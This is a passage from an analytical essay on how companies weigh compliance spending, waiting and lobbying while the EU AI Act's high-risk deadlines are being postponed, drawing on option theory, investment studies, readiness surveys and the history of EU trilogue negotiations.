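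The comparison is loose because, in the model, the change comes when the industry reaches a certain size and each firm's output is limited by its equipment, whereas one software company can serve a whole market without other firms entering. The model still supports Stokey's point that a firm with close competitors has less reason to pause.

### Customers who ask first

Sharma, founder of Move78 International, argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many AI vendors outside the EU will get their first serious questions about the Act from a customer. Buyers renew contracts and review supplier risks on their own schedules. Sharma offers no figures on how often buyers ask, but the argument is plausible. A three-year contract signed in January 2027 will run for two years after the high-risk rules begin, so an employer buying CV-sorting software has good reason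 to ask now how the seller will comply.

Demands like these change the calculation because they arrive whether or not legislators move the date. A customer who leaves in March because the seller has no documentation is lost under every legal outcome. If *C* is the profit lost this way, waiting is cheaper only when

*p* > (*L* + *C*) / (*K* + *L* − *bK′*)

In the example where only the date moves, the threshold without customer losses is 86%. A loss of €50,000 raises it to 93%, and a loss of €100,000 to 100%. Waiting could save at most €100,000 in that example, so losing a single contract worth that much would remove any reason to wait.

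The exemption for existing products is also less useful when customers want evidence of good governance. Shadow AI Watch argues that large buyers will not accept an early launch date as that evidence. A legally exempt seller could still have to produce much of the evidence the rule would require in order to win business. This depends on the market, since a small employer buying a cheap tool online may never ask for it.

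### Choosing without a probability

Managers sometimes disagree so much about the odds that they don't want to use any forecast. They can still compare plans by regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the outcome that occurs. A cautious rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Decision theorists call this minimax regret.

The table uses the same costs as the staging example. Each cell gives a plan's cost, with the regret in brackets, both in thousands of euros.

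| Plan | Rule arrives on time | Only the date moves | Date moves and duties shrink | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything now | 1,000 (0) | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (370) | 370 |
| Do nothing yet | 1,600 (600) | 900 (0) | 630 (0) | 600 |
| Do the common work, then wait | 1,200 (200) | 910 (10) | 640 (10) | 200 |

The staged plan wins, although it is never the cheapest in any single column. It does fairly well whatever legislators decide.

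The method does not account for how likely each outcome is. If managers were 99% sure of a postponement, doing nothing yet would have a slightly lower expected cost than the staged plan, but managers using the table would still choose staging because of the remaining 1%.

The answer can also depend on which outcomes the table includes. Suppose the company can't divide the work and has to choose between doing everything now and doing nothing yet. With the three outcomes above, it should do everything now, since the largest regret from that choice is 370, compared with 600 for doing nothing yet. Adding a fourth outcome, in which legislators drop the rule, raises the largest regret from doing everything now to 1,000. The method then favors doing nothing yet, even if nobody thinks the rule has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dropped.

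A manager who leaves far-fetched outcomes out of the table is already judging how likely they are, and it is usually better to do that openly, as a range. On these figures, if a postponement would move only the date, the staged plan has the lowest expected cost when the chance of postponement is between 69% and 98%. If the duties would also shrink, the range is 36% to 98%. Managers who disagree about the exact chance may still all have estimates inside the range.

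## What companies and laboratories have done under unsettled rules

Option theory predicts that while a rule is unsettled, companies will delay spending they cannot reverse and go ahead with cheap work that keeps their choices open. Economists have tested the first prediction many times, mostly on investment in factories and equipment. The evidence on AI is newer and much weaker, and much of it comes from companies' own accounts of their decisions.

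### Measuring policy uncertainty with newspapers

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, counted articles in ten US newspapers that contained a word for uncertainty, a word for the economy and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". They divided each newspaper's monthly count by the number of articles it published that month, put the ten sets of results on a common scale and averaged them. To check the method, they had students read 12,000 articles and judge whether each was about policy uncertainty. An index built from the students' judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the automated one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

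The researchers then compared listed US companies with differing dependence on government spending, using 708,398 quarterly observations of 21,636 companies from 1985 to 2012. When the index rose, companies in industries that sell a lot to the federal government cut investment more than other companies in the same quarter. The index rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. For a company that makes a quarter of its sales to the government, the estimates imply that a rise of that size lowers the quarterly investment rate by 0.68 percentage points, about a sixth of the typical 4.2%, and lowers employment growth by 4.6 points. Sales barely changed, which fits the theory that uncertainty should affect hard-to-reverse commitments before it affects output.

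Government contracts are an imperfect stand-in for regulation, because a defence contractor unsure whether Congress will fund a missile has a different problem from a software company unsure when its conformity assessment is due. Baker and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of regulatory uncertainty by using separate indexes for health care and financial regulation. They estimate that doubling the health care index lowers the quarterly investment rate of health care companies by about 0.8 percentage points, while doubling the financial regulation index lowers the rate of financial companies by only about 0.1 points.

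Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used the same kind of index and found a strong negative link between policy uncertainty and investment. The link was stronger for companies whose investments are harder to reverse, as option theory predicts. According to a Purdue University press release, *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), quarterly investment rates fell by 8.7% on average when uncertainty doubled, so a company that normally invested 4% would have invested about 3.65%. The fall deepened for four or five quarters, and the recovery took two to three years. Companies caught up, but far more slowly than in Stokey's model, where investment rebounds in a sudden burst.

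### Policy uncertainty or a weak economy?

Companies invest less in a recession because their customers buy less. Governments also respond to recessions with new policies, so newspapers write more about policy and uncertainty. A link between the index and low investment could therefore appear even if uncertainty had no effect on any company.

Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, tested this explanation on twelve text-based measures. Earlier economic conditions accounted for more than half of the variation over time in most of them. The researchers split each measure into a part predictable from earlier wages, prices, employment, output and consumer sentiment, and a remainder. Only the predictable part was linked to lower investment. The remainder still rose around events such as the 9/11 attacks and the dispute over the US debt ceiling, but it had no effect on investment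 in most tests and a slightly positive effect in some.

This result is a serious problem for the 8.7% estimate, which relies on a single national index. But it does not show that uncertainty is harmless. Akey and colleagues point out that the predictable part may contain real uncertainty that their method cannot separate from the downturn. The comparison of government suppliers with other companies is less vulnerable because it removes any effect a recession has on all companies equally. But a recession can affect suppliers differently, and Baker and colleagues say their results are not necessarily causal.

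Elections whose dates are fixed by law offer a cleaner test, because a recession cannot trigger them. US companies cut capital investment by up to 15% before elections, according to *Candace Jens*, a Freeman Magazine article about the finance professor who did the research.

Another approach is to find policy news that the economy did not cause. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, identified 146 events in US climate policy with mainly political, ideological or climate-related causes, such as changes in US participation in the Paris Agreement. Some events pointed to stricter rules and others to looser ones, so the researchers removed the part of the news coverage that reflected a change in strictness and kept the part that reflected uncertainty.

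One study estimates that a 50% rise in climate policy uncertainty, roughly the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, reduces private investment by nearly 2% and output by 0.5%. Among listed companies, investment fell by 2% on average and research spending by 1.6%, with larger falls at companies more exposed to climate change. This is probably the best evidence that regulatory uncertainty itself reduces investment, but the effect is modest, so a whole industry is unlikely to stop spending because one law is under negotiation.

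Mining, oil and gas companies and utilities, by contrast, invested more at first. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that they were hurrying to start polluting projects before stricter rules arrived. The AI Act's exemption for products already on the market gives sellers of high-risk systems a similar reason to hurry.

### Companies that did not wait

When the EU introduced its market for carbon dioxide permits, power companies in Germany faced an expensive rule and a high level of uncertainty that cleared up in sudden steps. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that together produced 80% of the country's electricity and found that they still did not necessarily postpone investments.

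The researchers identified three motives. Companies wanted to secure resources that would give them an edge over competitors, make better use of those they already had, and relieve pressure from institutions around them. All three have plausible equivalents in AI. A medical device maker may want an early place in an assessor's queue, a bank may already have a team that tests its credit models, and a software seller may have customers demanding evidence of good governance. The research is a case study of one industry, so it shows that companies can have good reasons to act early, but not how often those reasons outweigh the reasons to wait.

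A later German survey suggests that delay is more common among large companies. The Cologne Institute for Economic Research found that 9.1% of companies had postponed investment because of energy policy, compared with 36.2% of those with turnover above €50 million (Clean Energy Wire, *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany*, 2017). The companies reported these reasons themselves, and a company that postponed a project for several reasons may prefer to blame the government.

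Uncertainty may affect research spending differently from building. *Waiting or Acting*, a study in *Management Science*, found that polluting companies did more green research and innovation when environmental rules were uncertain. The study used political polarisation in US House votes to isolate uncertainty that the companies had not caused, and also compared companies before and after the government proposed a new power plant rule in 2018. Research, like Hydro-Québec's environmental review, can become more attractive as uncertainty grows.

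The climate study, however, found that research spending fell especially sharply in the fossil fuel and utility sectors. Both findings could be right if companies cut their total research budgets but spent a larger share on green projects. It is therefore unclear whether a company facing an unsettled AI rule would spend more or less on a tool for testing bias. The evidence that companies delay large, irreversible projects is stronger and includes the study of US coal plants under the mercury rule.

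### What AI Act readiness surveys measure

On 1 April 2026, four months before the original deadline for high-risk systems, the regulatory advisory company Vision Compliance (2026) announced that 78% of organisations had taken no meaningful steps to comply with the AI Act. The organisations were its own clients. Its press release gives no sample size and ends with an advertisement for its AI Act services.

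By late July the same figure had been credited to a better-known source, "a Deloitte survey", in Ellison's *The EU AI Act Employer Deadline You Were Counting Down To* (2026). The wording was very close to the press release. The site calls its writers "minds", so an AI system may have written the article. Deloitte's *Umfrage AI Act* (2024) instead found that 48.6% of companies had not yet worked intensively on preparing for the Act. According to Deloitte Legal's *Deloitte Survey*, the respondents were 500 managers who dealt with the topic at their companies. Tech Monitor reported that 53.8% in the same survey had taken none of the listed measures. Readers could therefore find 49%, 54% and 78% all attributed to Deloitte, though only the first two came from it.

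Another German survey from September 2024 shows much less preparation. Bitkom's *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) found that only 3% of companies had looked at the Act intensively, while another 21% were working on it. About a quarter had never heard of it. Bitkom represents digital companies, but its survey covered companies in general, whereas Deloitte asked managers already involved with the subject. This probably explains much of the difference.

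Some surveys ask about AI governance in general, which is easier to achieve than compliance with the AI Act. PEX Network's *EU AI Act 2026* reports that, of 220 professionals surveyed in 2025, 43% said their organisation had an AI governance policy and 29% said it had none. In a random sample of that size, the 43% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, but members of a trade network are unlikely to be a random sample.

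| Survey | Date | Who answered | Finding | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | September 2024 | German companies | 3% had looked at the Act intensively | Represents digital companies |
| Deloitte | September 2024 | 500 managers in Germany | 48.6% had not prepared intensively | Sells advice on compliance |
| PEX Network | 2025 | 220 professionals | 43% had an AI governance policy | Serves the profession it surveyed |
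| Vision Compliance | April 2026 | Its own clients | 78% had taken no meaningful steps | Sells AI Act services |

The rows of the table cannot be read as a trend, because the questions and respondents differ in each one. The percentages also do not show why companies were unprepared. A company may have considered the risks and decided to wait, may have no high-risk systems, or may never have read the law.

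Vision Compliance found that 83% of its clients had no inventory of their AI systems. This suggests neglect rather than a deliberate choice to keep options open, because companies need an inventory under almost any version of the rules.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that staff often use forthcoming rules such as the AI Act to persuade managers to pay for work on responsible AI. This argument works especially well in organisations with established legal departments. If postponing the rules weakens it, companies could spend less even on work that would benefit them now.

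### How banks and other companies reacted to the new dates

On 22 June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that EU banks welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems. The postponement was still five weeks from taking effect, and it gave banks no extra time to tell customers about their chatbots. The banks' reaction doesn't show that they stopped work, and no published figures seem to show how many cut or rescheduled their compliance budgets.

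*MARLA* (2026), which proposes a framework for how companies and regulators can learn from each other, describes a pilot in which researchers and a bank evaluated bias. A company that volunteers for such a pilot is probably better prepared than most. The paper also notes that conformity assessments for high-risk systems would have produced most of the formal evidence on how compliance works, but the postponement has delayed it. Companies waiting for others to find out what works may therefore all have to wait longer.

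In August 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, Bertuzzi's *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* described companies as being in "regulatory limbo", with a decision expected in September at the earliest. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the Bertelsmann Stiftung foundation based on 15 interviews and a workshop, identified the slow development of standards and delays in setting up national authorities as obstacles. The interviews are useful for learning what companies find difficult, but there are too few to estimate how many companies paused.

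After the new dates took effect, Ethisphere, which sells services to ethics and compliance teams, reported that such teams at 134 organisations were adopting AI faster than they could document or monitor it. If the finding is right, some of the people responsible for checking their company's AI are, like other teams, behind on documenting and monitoring the AI they use themselves.

### Products held back from the EU

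AI developers have several times launched products elsewhere first and blamed European law. In three prominent cases, the law had already been adopted, but it was unclear how regulators would interpret it.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | What happened in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | May 2023 in most countries | Launched in July 2023 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Launched at the end of March 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
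| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence still excluded EU developers in April 2025 | GDPR |

Bard is the clearest case because a regulator confirmed the problem. In June 2023, the Irish Data Protection Commission said that Google had not given it the information it needed before a planned launch. Google added information and controls for users and launched the chatbot a month later. The delay was short, and the data protection law that caused it had already applied for five years.

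Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features in the EU because of "regulatory uncertainties" under the Digital Markets Act, which can require large platforms to make their systems work with competitors' products. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the decision as a sign that the features would harm competition. In October, months before the Commission adopted detailed decisions on how Apple had to open its systems, Apple announced that the features would reach European iPhones the following April. Apple evidently did not need every question answered to launch. Legal uncertainty may have caused the delay, but the public evidence for that is mainly Apple's own statement.

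Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was "unpredictable". Meta was concerned about training on Europeans' personal data, and had just paused plans to do so at the Irish regulator's request. It still intended to offer the models in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is almost identical. This supports Meta's claim that it was worried about the regulators rather than the wording of the law, although it does not rule out other motives.

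Later events support the claim only in part. The EU's data protection authorities issued an opinion on AI training in December 2024, and Meta began training on public posts by European users in May 2025, as a company waiting for clarity would. But when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the licence again barred developers based in the EU from using the multimodal models directly, though people there could use products that contained them. Withholding a product also gives a company an argument for changing the law, so outsiders cannot accept its explanation without other evidence.

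### Signing the code of practice

The 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a natural experiment, because every large developer saw the same final text on 10 July and faced the same duties from 2 August. Signing was voluntary and gave a company a recognised way to show that it complied with the law. Companies that did not sign still had to comply and would have to show this in some other way.

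Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. It said that parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

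Legal uncertainty cannot by itself explain these choices, because all the companies faced it. Google also publicly warned that the code might depart from EU copyright law, slow approvals and expose trade secrets, but it signed. The companies must have differed in how burdensome the commitments were for them, or in how much they valued good relations with the Commission. Meta's stated reason may be sincere, but refusing also left it less certain about what evidence the Commission would accept.

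The decision had limited immediate consequences because the Commission could not yet fine developers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the Commission gained that power in August 2026. A developer that did not sign therefore had a year to see how the Commission treated others before fines became possible. This made refusing a little more like waiting, although the duties already applied.

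### Safety frameworks before the law required them

Some laboratories wrote their own safety rules while legislators were still negotiating. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models. The policy called for stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

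Legal duties came later. EU rules on the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. Companies that already had a framework could adapt it. The early work was useful under more than one law and fairly cheap compared with training a model, which makes it a good example of work worth doing first.

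The companies mostly presented the frameworks as a response to the dangers of their models, so legal uncertainty was not necessarily the cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it, which suggests he hoped to influence future law as well as prepare for it. Public pressure also mattered, particularly for companies that published their frameworks only after making a promise to governments.

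Because companies can also rewrite a voluntary framework, it is easier to adopt early but less reliable as a commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that treats its framework as preparation for a binding law should check which parts it could still change once the law applies.

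### Measured effects of pending AI rules

Little research measures how pending AI rules affect investment, hiring or launches. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined device approvals, patent filings and venture capital for AI-enabled medical devices over six years, before and after the Act was announced. Most of the data showed no sustained, statistically significant change, although one source showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries.

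This is evidence against a dramatic collapse, but the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's stricter medical devices regulation began to apply the following month, so their effects are hard to separate. The AI Act's high-risk duties were also years away, which gave companies little reason to stop. The study does not cover how companies behaved in the first half of 2026, when the deadline was close and the postponement was uncertain.

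The GDPR offers a comparison with more data. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a chart covering 2014 to 2020. It shows US investors' monthly deals with EU start-ups falling from around 80 to 50, while their deals with US start-ups rose from about 200 to 350. The GDPR's text was final two years before it began to apply, so any effect after that date probably reflects the burden of the rules more than doubt about what legislators would decide. European investors also made fewer deals with US start-ups, which suggests that something besides the burden on European companies also affected investment.

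*Studying AI Act Mentions* examines how developers refer to the Act on Hugging Face, a platform with more than four million public collections of models, data and applications. Model pages mostly mention the Act to document the model itself, while application pages offer tools and resources related to the law. Counting these mentions does not measure compliance, because a developer can mention the Act without complying with it, or the reverse.

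The AI omnibus would allow a better test. Researchers could compare spending and launches for hiring tools, whose deadline moved, with those for chatbots, whose deadline did not, before and after the omnibus was proposed in November 2025. If companies paused because of the proposal, work on hiring tools should have slowed relative to work on chatbots, whereas a general downturn would affect both.

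## Lobbying while the text is open

While a text is open, companies can try to persuade legislators to postpone it, rewrite it or leave it alone. Even a small change in the odds of a rule change can be worth a lot of money to a company, though it rarely learns whether its own lobbying made a difference.

### Getting into a closed negotiation

Trilogues are closed meetings of a fairly small group, but lobbyists know who attends and talk to them all the time. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning (2021), in *Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making*, interviewed 55 insiders, from the EU institutions and national delegations, and 45 outsiders, mostly from interest groups. They found that the four-column documents, which compare the institutions' positions, circulate freely among people with contacts in Brussels. One party adviser in the Parliament said leaking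 them was routine. An assistant to a member described getting calls from lobbyists for hours after each meeting.

A lobbyist with a leaked document can see which words are still in dispute and suggest a sentence that both sides might accept. Negotiators sometimes ask for help. A trade union official told the researchers that advisers would ring during fast technical talks to check whether a compromise would work in practice. But lobbyists find out less as a deal gets close and the institutions concentrate on each other, so a company that wants particular wording in the final text probably has to supply it before the last session.

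National governments are the main route into the Council. A law normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block it if they represent more than 35%. A company with a strong case in Berlin or Paris can therefore achieve a lot without speaking to most of the other governments. The government about to take over the Council presidency also attracts heavy lobbying, mostly in private.

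Officials and politicians also use outside groups to influence one another. One national official told Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning that his delegation used companies and campaign groups to influence the Parliament during trilogues. The researchers counted 63 descriptions of officials or politicians using outside groups in this way. In 20 of them, people in the Parliament used campaign groups to pressure the Council.

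Access differed most between organisations with a Brussels office and those without one. People in the Council shared information more readily with business than with campaign groups, while the Parliament was open to both. The study left out individual companies and national associations, so it can't show how a medium-sized software seller would fare on its own. Such a seller would most likely depend on a European association or a consultancy.

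Publishing the documents would help outsiders. After an inquiry into trilogues, the European Ombudsman (2016), who handles complaints about EU institutions, sent the Council proposals for doing so. Wired-Gov's *Ombudsman calls for more trilogues transparency* (2016) lists what she wanted published, including meeting dates, summary agendas, both legislators' positions and the names of the decision-makers. She wanted the documents that track the talks to be published only after the negotiations had ended. The EU General Court ruled in *Judgment of the General Court* (2018) that institutions could not presume four-column documents to be confidential.

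The Parliament still did not routinely publish trilogue documents. During the AI Act trilogues in 2023, the Ombudsman called on it to do so without waiting for requests, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and three other groups. The Parliament does release them on request. Records on AsktheEU, a site for requesting EU documents, show that it gave one applicant 60 trilogue documents, with a warning that nothing in the compromise column counts as agreed.

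But the institutions have 15 working days to answer a request for documents and can extend that deadline, so a company that relies on formal requests will often get the documents after the dispute is over. Someone who asked for the AI omnibus documents on 29 April 2026, the day after the talks failed, could not have counted on an answer before the second half of May. Negotiators reached their deal on 7 May.

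### What a few percentage points are worth

The value of lobbying to a company, before its cost, is

change in probability × saving if the rule changes

In the earlier example, a company that has put off all its compliance work pays €1.6 million if the rule arrives on time. If legislators postpone and lighten the duties, it pays €630,000 in today's money, so the change saves it €970,000. Raising the chance of that change by five percentage points is worth 0.05 × €970,000 = €48,500 to the company.

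For 100 companies in the same position, the five points are worth €4.85 million. Suppose the campaign to achieve them costs €500,000. No single company would pay for it, but an association could charge each member €5,000 and leave them all much better off.

Each member would still do better by letting the others pay. If one member's €5,000 produces a hundredth of the effect, it raises the chance of a change by 0.05 percentage points, which is worth €485 to that member. The member is therefore €4,515 better off not contributing, and it still benefits from any postponement. Economists call this free-riding. Mancur Olson, who wrote the standard account in 1965, argued that associations overcome this by offering things that only members receive, such as advice and early information.

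A very large company has less reason to free-ride. If its saving were €97 million, the same five points would be worth €4.85 million to it alone, and it could pay for the whole campaign. Companies also have reason to lobby alone for changes that would benefit few others, such as a definition that excludes their own product.

The saving depends on how much work the company has already done:

| Company's position | Cost if the rule arrives on time | Cost if the date moves and duties shrink | Saving | Value of five points |
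|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has done nothing yet | €1,600,000 | €630,000 | €970,000 | €48,500 |
| Has done the common work | €1,200,000 | €640,000 | €560,000 | €28,000 |
| Has fully complied | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Has fully complied and would lose €200,000 in profit to unprepared rivals | €1,000,000 | €1,200,000 | −€200,000 | −€10,000 |

Companies that have done the least to prepare gain the most from a delay. Those that have finished gain nothing and may lose an advantage they paid for, but their losses are often smaller than the others' gains. On these figures, almost five companies in the last row would together have as much at stake as one in the first.

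Lobbying for one change can also reduce the chance of another. The April 2026 talks failed over product laws such as the one on machinery, although both legislators wanted the new dates. Suppose that dispute cut the chance of a timely postponement by five percentage points. If only the date was going to change, a postponement would have saved each unprepared company €700,000. The dispute would then have cost each of them €35,000 in expected value, or €3.5 million for 100 companies. Many of them, like the seller of CV-sorting software, had nothing to gain from an exemption for machinery.

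All of this assumes that someone can estimate how much lobbying changes the probability of an outcome, and usually nobody can. A company can at least tell when there is little left to gain. Once a postponement is 95% likely, even a perfect campaign can add only five percentage points. It also makes sense for someone outside the campaign to make the forecast.

### Does lobbying in Brussels work?

Business loses more often than one would expect from its budgets. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) collected the positions of 1,043 interest groups, companies and other non-state actors on 112 disputed issues from 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. The final laws tended to move policy towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business wanted. Business did better when an issue caused little conflict or when the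 Parliament had a limited role. Two earlier studies had found that the type of group made no difference.

The result depends on what counts as losing. The researchers compared each final law with the rules that would have applied without it. On a scale where 0 is no new regulation and 100 is the Commission's proposal, companies that want 0 and get a law at 60 have lost 60 points, even if their lobbying prevented the other 40.

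Dür and colleagues explain the pattern by the Commission's tendency to propose new rules, which increase its influence. Citizen groups tend to support such rules while business usually defends the existing ones, so citizen groups start with the advantage of wanting the same change as the Commission. The AI omnibus reversed these roles, because the Commission wanted to relax a strict law and citizen groups defended it. By the researchers' reasoning, business should have done better than usual in 2026, so their finding is a poor guide to who wins when the EU deregulates.

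Lobbyists may also win before a proposal exists, by keeping an issue off the agenda. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen acknowledge this objection to their result in a later paper, *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. Stevens reports in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* that citizen groups were more likely than business to influence what got on or stayed off the agenda, especially when they attracted media attention. That finding weakens the objection but doesn't settle it, because successful efforts to keep an issue quiet are hard to observe.

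Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, found that wealthy groups had more influence on EU policy, except on issues with heavy news coverage. This suggests that a company can expect more from lobbying on the definition of a safety component than on a ban on sexual deepfakes.

The trilogue interviews are consistent with the work on business losses, though the numbers are small. Interviewees made 24 observations about campaign groups' influence in the Parliament, and the researchers classed 13 of them as strong influence, compared with 3 of 22 for business. In the Council, they classed 8 of 22 observations as strong influence for campaign groups and 3 of 22 for business, even though business had better access there. These figures count remarks in interviews, and campaigners may be keener than corporate lobbyists to describe their victories.

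### How expecting a delay can cause one

A company that thinks a postponement is likely may stop preparing. If many companies stop, their being unprepared becomes an argument for the postponement, because legislators do not want to force hundreds of useful products off the market on the same day.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the chance of a postponement is 20% if every company is ready and 90% if none is, and that it rises steadily in between. If *s* is the share of companies that are not ready, the chance is

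*p* = 0.20 + 0.70*s*

Suppose also that every company has the 62% threshold from the example with lighter duties, and so waits only if it thinks a change is more likely than that. If they all expect each other to prepare, the chance of a change is 20% and they all prepare. If they all expect each other to wait, the chance is 90% and they all wait. Either expectation turns out to be correct. The tipping point is when 60% of companies are unready, where 0.20 + 0.70*s* = 0.62.

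If the date would move but the duties would stay the same, the threshold is 86% and the tipping point rises to about 94%. Companies then stay prepared unless they expect almost no others to be prepared. But being late may also become less risky when many others are late, because a supervisor cannot act against all of them at once. If the loss from late compliance is halved to €300,000, the threshold in the case with lighter duties falls to 45% and the tipping point falls to 36%.

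No company has a reason to stay unready just to help the campaign. In an industry of 1,000 companies, one more unready company raises the chance of postponement by 0.07 percentage points, which is worth about €680 to that company. The danger comes from what companies believe about one another, which trade associations help to shape. When an association tells its members that a delay is coming, it makes the delay a little more likely, so members have reason to treat the forecast with some caution.

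The AI omnibus fits the model only partly. Legislators justified it by citing delays that companies had not directly caused, although surveys showing that companies were unprepared may have added to the pressure. Many companies were also unprepared for the GDPR in May 2018, but it still applied on schedule.

Legislators can weaken the incentive by giving extra time only to companies that have started work on compliance. The EU did this with medical devices in 2023. To use the longer transition, most manufacturers had to apply to an assessor by May 2024 and sign a contract with one by September 2024. The AI omnibus gave companies the same extension regardless of how much of the work they had done.

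### Companies that asked the EU not to wait

The second postponement of the deforestation regulation is a test of whether companies that comply early oppose delay. The Dairy Site's *Food giants urge EU to stick to deforestation law timeline* (2025) names Nestlé, Ferrero and Olam Agri among the companies that objected.

Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* (2025) reproduces part of a letter that 26 companies and organisations in cocoa, dairy, rubber, wood and other sectors sent to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, on 2 October. The signatories wrote that they and their suppliers, including small farmers, had invested in the belief that the timetable was reliable, and that a delay would add to their costs and cause suppliers to lose interest. According to ESG Today's *Nestlé, Mars, Other Companies Warn Against Another Delay*, they also argued that a delay would be unfair to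 businesses that had already paid to comply.

The table of savings predicts this for companies that have finished their work. A company that has traced its cocoa to individual farms pays for the tracing system whether or not the law applies, but without the law, a rival that has no such system can keep buying cheaper beans. Several signatories also had a reputational motive for supporting the law, because they sell well-known brands and had made public promises about forests.

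The companies that complied early failed to keep the deadline in place. The rest of the industry, and trading partners such as the United States and Brazil, had strongly opposed the law. The early compliers may also have been too few, or had too little at stake individually, to match the companies that needed more time. A company that prepares early cannot count on its own investment to preserve a deadline.

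No similar letter from companies seems to have played much part in the debate over the AI omnibus. One likely reason is that, without harmonised standards, almost no company could claim to have finished its compliance work.

### The 2023 fight over foundation models

An earlier dispute shows how a few governments can reopen a text late in the process. The Parliament's June 2023 mandate contained binding duties for foundation models, now called general-purpose models. By October, negotiators were moving towards stricter duties for the most powerful models and lighter ones for the rest. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected that approach and proposed rules for the uses of AI and codes of conduct, at first without penalties, for the models themselves.

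France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, hoped to compete with the big American developers. Its advisers included Cédric O, a shareholder and former French minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, had just announced a large funding round backed by major German companies. Both companies argued that strict rules for models would hurt European developers that were trying to catch up.

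The three governments represented about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block a deal in the Council. Without a deal, negotiations would have run close to the 2024 elections. Winning over these three governments therefore put lobbyists in a strong position to ask for changes.

The companies got some of what they wanted. The deal of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, including documentation and a copyright policy. Tougher duties, such as testing for serious risks, apply to the most powerful models. Legislators presumed a model to be in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which probably no European model had reached at the time. The deal also included codes, as a way of showing compliance with the binding duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes the result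 as a severe weakening of most of the duties in a 36-hour session. That is a fair reading when the deal is compared with the Parliament's mandate, but the companies did not get the main thing they wanted from the three governments' proposal, which was codes without binding duties.

The companies' effect on the outcome is harder to judge. Their public arguments closely resembled those of their governments, and Cédric O had unusually good contacts. But France had wanted a national AI champion for years, and might have defended Mistral without being asked. In February 2024, two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament felt misled, because they had heard that lighter rules would help Europe become less dependent on American companies. Legislators had no easy way to check that claim in November.

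### The campaign to postpone the AI Act

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission publicly refused to "stop the clock" the next day. Siemens' chief executive did not sign a letter asking for a delay, because he thought the request did not go far enough. His company wanted the rules changed.

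The requests became more specific in the autumn, when the Commission asked for views on its simplification plans. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes several of them. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope both wanted the duties to start at least 12 months after the supporting documents arrived. Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement while it reformed the Act.

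At the time, the technology industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, according to the same two groups' analysis of the EU's transparency register (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that the industry had 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699, and that 437 of them had passes to enter the Parliament.

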